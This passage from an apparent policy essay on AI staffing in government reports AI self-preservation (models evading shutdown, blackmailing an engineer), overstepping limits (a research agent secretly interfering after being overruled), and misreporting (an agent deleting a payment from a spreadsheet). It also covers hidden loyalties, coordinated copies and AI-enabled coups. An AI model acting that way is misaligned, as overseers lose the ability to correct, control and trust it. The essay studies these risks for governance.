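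One of Niu's remedies, which would apply to people and AI alike, is to attach to each important recommendation a record of which documents the system found but left out, and why. An auditor could then check whether the system regularly omitted one kind of evidence.

### Systems and suppliers that an agency cannot do without

Attorneys general tolerated Hoover partly because they needed his agents for their own cases. An agency could come to need an AI system in the same way if it dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

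Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency. They add two others, assessability (whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions) and contestability (whether people can effectively challenge those decisions). They expect the money AI saves to lead governments to use more of it and let their own expertise decline, until taking the work back costs too much.

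To see how the public might react, Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in Britain and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, people did the work. In others, AI did it, and the text explained the advantages of using AI. Some of the AI descriptions also included a paragraph about dependency, assessability or contestability.

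Readers who learned only of AI's benefits trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, with average scores of 3.71 and 3.21, but they also felt less in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average sense of having lost control was about 4.5, compared with 4.14 among those who read about human officials. It rose to 5.43 when the description also mentioned dependency, and the other two problems had almost the same effect. Trust then fell below its level among those who read about human officials.

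The experiment measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they or their representatives really have. The descriptions of human officials also included no comparable warning, such as that a caseworker may be biased or hard to dismiss, so some of the effect may come from reading any warning at all.

Even so, the results suggest that faster service from AI could win an agency the kind of public support that made politicians reluctant to overrule Pinchot's foresters. The agency might lose that support if there were a public argument about who was in charge.

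The agency may depend on a company as well as on the AI system. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72 percent of fully deployed federal AI uses, counting only those for which agencies disclosed who developed them. Agencies built more of their early projects themselves, but apparently relied on outsiders to put systems into service.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this kind of dependence. The Pentagon was already using Claude for classified work. Brookings mentions *Wall Street Journal* reports that Claude was used, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

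On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The president's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that the department could not stop using the model immediately. But no attorney general could have replaced the FBI in six months. A supplier also has much less power than Hoover had if it has close competitors, as Anthropic did. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order.

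Competition protects a government only if switching is cheap enough. Suppose a company's terms cost an agency $10 million a year, and replacing the company's system would cost $50 million. A secretary who expects to leave in three years will probably accept the terms, because switching would save only $30 million by then. The next secretary will face the same choice, perhaps with fewer staff who could manage the switch.

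It is harder to say which outcome would have served elected control better. Anthropic, which nobody had elected, was limiting what an elected administration could do. But Congress had not settled by law how the military could use AI for either purpose, so the administration was asking for freedom that Congress had not clearly granted. A statute would be a better place for such limits than a contract, because voters could see who wrote it and legislators could change it.

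### Permanence across administrations

Career officials often outlast the politicians who command them, as Hoover outlasted most of his. An AI system can outlast both and keep following instructions from officials who have left. Suppose one administration tells a system to investigate every benefit claim with a fraud score above 70. Three administrations later, the agency may still use that threshold to decide whom to investigate, although nobody in office chose it and few people know it exists.

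Brookings matched at least 1,000 uses of AI by name in the inventories for 2024 and 2025, so at least that many survived the change from President Biden to President Trump. FedScoop reported that only about 9 percent of the uses in the later inventory had been retired. This is evidence that AI systems last, but not that they resist control, because both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI. Better evidence of resistance would be a system that kept applying a policy after a new president had rejected it, but no such case is well known.

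AI is in some ways less permanent than a civil service, because a new administration can rewrite a system's instructions in an afternoon, while changing the habits of thousands of officials takes years. This helps a president who knows the instructions exist, but it helps Congress much less unless the agency publishes them.

The supplier can also change a system between elections. An updated model may produce a different decision on the same application without any official having decided anything. A manager at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, said at the event Will covered that the agency uses only specific models so that it can "trust exactly what these models are going to produce".

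AI may also influence who supervises it. The federal personnel office told agencies in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter risk checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Even a tool that only helps to rank applicants affects which ones a manager considers. In Turkey, Gülen's followers gained power partly by filling the posts of officers they had helped to jail. A misaligned AI with a role in hiring could gain power in a similar but less visible way, by favouring applicants who were unlikely to question it.

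### Many copies of one model

None of the historical agencies had a staff of identical officials. If each of 1,000 caseworkers has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will misread it, and their colleagues may notice that they are deciding cases differently. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them misread the rule. The average number of errors is the same, but if the copies misread the rule, every applicant gets the wrong answer, and asking another copy for a second opinion won't reveal the mistake.

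Uniform mistakes do have advantages. They harm so many people that some are likely to complain, and once someone finds the error, the agency can correct every copy at once.

Deliberate coordination would be more dangerous. Human conspirators have to recruit others, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. Copies of a misaligned model would start with the same aims, and each might predict what the others would do without sending a message that an overseer could read. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that AI agents had communicated and acted together without authorisation.

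An agency could give related jobs to models from different companies, which would also make it less dependent on any one supplier. The models would still share some weaknesses, because companies train them on much of the same text. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies are dividing work this way. Brookings found that most entries in the federal inventory gave no details of how the system was developed, so Congress cannot use the inventory to work out how many agencies rely on the same model.

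## Sources of autonomy and checks that AI staff would remove

J. Edgar Hoover wanted to keep running the FBI, Mark Felt wanted to run it after him, and some patent examiners were lenient with companies that might hire them. An AI system has no career, so it should have no such reasons to escape control. But the ambitions and fears that led some officials to escape control also led many to obey the law, and occasionally to refuse or expose an order.

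### Motives an AI system lacks

Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies can hold officials to account only because officials respond to penalties. Officials value promotion and a secure income, and they don't want to spend years in prison. An AI system has none of this at stake. No oil company can offer it a job, although it may still favour an industry if its supplier does. It also lacks the lifelong attachment to an institution that made Felt defend the FBI's independence.

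The deterrence rule described earlier multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty. If no penalty can hurt an AI system, the product is zero even when inspectors catch every violation. Courts can still punish the system's superiors, but usually only with proof of what they knew or ordered.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for loyal systems that break the law whenever this serves the person they work for. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison forged the note, he could not sue it, because the statute that allows such suits applies only to a "person". He might have no one else to sue, since the medical staff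 were deceived too and the state may be immune. The paper suggests that Congress could close this gap by letting people sue the government directly.

### Motives that training may put back

AI systems can still behave as though they had something to protect. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, disabled or evaded a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The rate of resistance reached 97 percent in one case, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

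These models may have avoided shutdown only to finish the task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that avoiding shutdown does not prove a motive to survive. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), raises a similar doubt about two earlier studies, one of which put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. Neither study looked for subtler forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

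*Existential Indifference* also describes a role-swap test by Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. If it invents costs of switching only when it plays the old system, it is probably biased against being replaced.

Developers could easily produce such a bias by accident. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports deliberately training models on single question-and-answer exchanges to object to shutdown because it would waste their working relationships and unfinished work. The models then made similar arguments in longer conversations. Ministers who try to close an office often hear the same arguments from its human staff, and sometimes the arguments are true.

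In 2025 researchers found that AI models placed in a fictional company would blackmail an engineer who planned to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly blame gaps in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Safety training had covered conversation but hardly any tool use, so in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about AI.

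Training on about 10,000 examples of models resisting similar temptations cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to about 3 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. But a good score does not always carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different ones.

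Models may also act out of something like loyalty to a cause. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment on a model's capacity for introspection. They ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But models often interfered openly without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

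The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to find them, so these rates don't predict how models behave in ordinary work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that the model might be in a test. Even a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could plausibly have a true sabotage rate as high as 16 percent.

### Refusing, delaying and resigning

In 2004 President Bush gave up part of his warrantless surveillance program when James Comey and Robert Mueller prepared to resign. The public would have learned from their resignations that something was wrong. If an AI system stopped work, it would look like a technical fault, and the agency could install a version that complied. Officials who work slowly also give legislators and courts time to find out about a plan. They may not have that time if AI carries out the plan in an afternoon.

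Human officials can also testify, as former Army agents did about the surveillance of civilians. A committee could question an AI system, and could put the same question to a thousand copies. But the agency might choose which version the committee questioned and what instructions that version had. The committee could not rely on the system's written reasoning either, because, as Lynch and colleagues warn, it may not show how the model really reached its decision.

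Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that officials' differing moral outlooks make whistleblowing and questioning orders possible. If an illegal order needs 20 officials who decide independently, and each is 95 percent likely to comply, all 20 will comply only 36 percent of the time. If copies of one model do all 20 jobs and respond identically, with the same 95 percent chance of complying, the order goes through 95 percent of the time. Real officials influence one another, so the human check is weaker than this calculation implies, and it did not prevent FBI agents from carrying out COINTELPRO for 15 years.

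### A leader who needs nobody's cooperation

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that, in the extreme case, advanced AI could do all these jobs while obeying one person. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces stayed out, so a leader would not have to automate the whole army.

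"AI-Enabled Coups" describes secret loyalties as a second danger. The head of an AI company could have its systems trained to appear law-abiding while serving him, and then use them to build later systems with the same hidden loyalty. If the army bought those later systems, its tests might not reveal whom they served. A third danger is that a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

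The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and, for some kinds of coup, machines that can replace soldiers. Forethought does not expect such systems to be blindly loyal by default, because armies and governments would face pressure to make them follow the law. The greater concern is that somebody will train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. In South Korea in 2024, soldiers' reluctance to drag legislators out of their chamber helped end martial law, a check that obedient machines would not have provided.

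Elected control could weaken well before any coup. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws against opponents. AI would have replaced the officials who might have objected to this selective enforcement.

An agency can therefore lose its autonomy and still become harder for Congress to control. In the earlier example with two principals, AI staff who did exactly what the president wanted would move policy from 5 to 3. That is twice as far from the 7 that Congress wanted, and the president could keep it there with a veto.

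More obedience has benefits. An obedient system would have destroyed the shellfish toxin when Nixon ordered it. Officials who merely dislike a president's policy could not quietly stall it. But obedient systems would also have shipped weapons to the Contras, and a prosecutor would have had fewer people to charge or call as witnesses.

### AI that puts the law above orders

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that government AI should obey its superiors only within the law. Human employees already have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, and soldiers must disobey some of them. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that a system follows the law before a government uses it for sensitive work. Congress could also declare official acts void if they came from a system that had not passed such a test. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe,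 Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter the government's AI less than its human employees.

AI systems can already reason about law fairly well. According to the workshop, OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. Deciding whose reading of the law a system should follow is harder. The system could predict how a court would rule, but many limits on the executive are never tested in court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department.

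In 2001, John Yoo wrote a legal opinion defending warrantless wiretapping by the NSA. If the NSA had used an AI system, the system would have had to either accept the opinion and start wiretapping, or reject it and overrule the president on a question no court had yet decided. *Law-Following AI* leaves this problem unsolved.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may allow acts that are harmless when one person does them but damaging when AI does them on a huge scale. So even an AI system that obeys every law could do things Congress would have banned if it had thought of them.

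The supplier trains the system and the agency writes its instructions. If the president can influence both, he or she can decide what the system treats as law, even though the system is meant to restrain the president. To prevent this, Congress would probably need to write the rule for resolving legal disputes into a statute and let someone outside the executive branch check that the system follows it.

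### Models that report wrongdoing

AI staff could also replace some of the lost whistleblowers. In a second simulation by Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a founder who was closing his company. In one run, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It later omitted a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder from a reply to an investor and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it told the lawyer what it had found and warned investors after the founder had ordered it to stop.

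An agency could not rely on such erratic behaviour, and more consistent reporting would produce many false reports. Suppose an AI system reads a million files a year, and 100 of them record serious abuses. If it reports 90 percent of those and mistakenly reports one in 1,000 of the others, it will make 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. The inspector general who received seven urgent complaints in six months would need many more staff, and each false report could expose secrets or harm an innocent person.

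It would be safer to let the system report only to an inspector general or a legislative committee, with the evidence attached, than to let it contact victims or journalists. But an agency head who controls the system's instructions could turn reporting off or have the reports sent to his or her own office. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard stalled in her own office.

### Complete records and repeatable tests

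An AI system could in principle record every order it receives, document it reads and draft it writes. Oliver North would have found such a record much harder to destroy if another institution held a copy. But Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital systems do not necessarily keep the records needed or prevent people from altering them.

The logs should therefore go automatically to someone outside the agency. The CIA could search the Senate investigators' files in 2014 because it ran the computers that held them. The logs also need to record changes to the system's instructions, or investigators may see an illegal act without learning who caused it.

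Auditors could also include illegal orders in the repeated tests described earlier. If a system refuses such orders in 300 out of 300 independent tests, it would probably obey them less than 1 percent of the time in similar situations. But it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, or if an order contains a trigger known only to the person it secretly serves. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model's internal workings, training data and training code, although the supplier controls access to all three.

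A test also covers only one version of a model with one set of instructions. The agency could change those instructions the next day, so a law requiring tests would have to require a new one after every important change.

### What the next government inherits

Peterson argues that records and tests can become dangerous after an election. To use AI in official decisions, agencies need stable rules about which outputs can proceed and which need review. These rules help expose lawbreaking, but a later government inherits them. Its officials can submit an order, see whether the system flags it, and revise the wording until it passes. In an agency staffed by people, a leader who wants to target opponents has to persuade many of them to bend the rules, and any of them might leak the plan.

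Let ρ be the chance that one attempt passes review and could do serious damage, and ψ the chance that it then survives legal challenge long enough to matter. If officials make M attempts at each of N procedures, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

If ρ is 1 percent, ψ is 50 percent, and officials try 20 versions at each of 10 procedures, they have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting them to two versions per procedure cuts this to about 10 percent. Faster courts would have the same effect if they reduced ψ to 5 percent.

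Peterson expects early record-keeping to reduce the total risk by stopping blatant abuses. Later standardisation may increase that risk, because there are fewer blatant abuses left to stop and insiders can predict the system more easily. A well-meaning government may then repair only part of what it inherits, since rebuilding a large system costs too much.

This is a mathematical model without data, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that predictable review helps insiders find loopholes. Clearer rules might also leave fewer loopholes, which Peterson acknowledges could cancel the effect. But law-following AI is clearly open to this kind of probing. If an auditor can test a system 300 times, so can a president's lawyers, who could keep rewording an order until the system stops refusing it. Political appointees should therefore get few trial runs, though outsiders should still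 be able to read the records.

### Misaligned staff and over-obedient staff

Misaligned AI staff would answer to no one. They might ignore the president as well as Congress, and dismissing the agency's head might change nothing. Over-obedient staff would answer only to the president, who could change their conduct at once, but Congress and the courts might be unable to find out what they were doing or to stop it.

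An AI system trained to carry out every order is less likely to pursue its own aims, but it will not refuse an illegal order. If it is instead trained to override any order it thinks is wrong, it may do what Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulated laboratory. A reasonable compromise is to let the system openly refuse clearly illegal orders and report them to a body named in law, but forbid it to sabotage the work or act in secret.

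The dangers can also follow one another. Forethought warns that a leader might seize power using AI that only appeared loyal, and that the AI might later take power for itself. By then the leader would have replaced the people who could have helped stop the AI.
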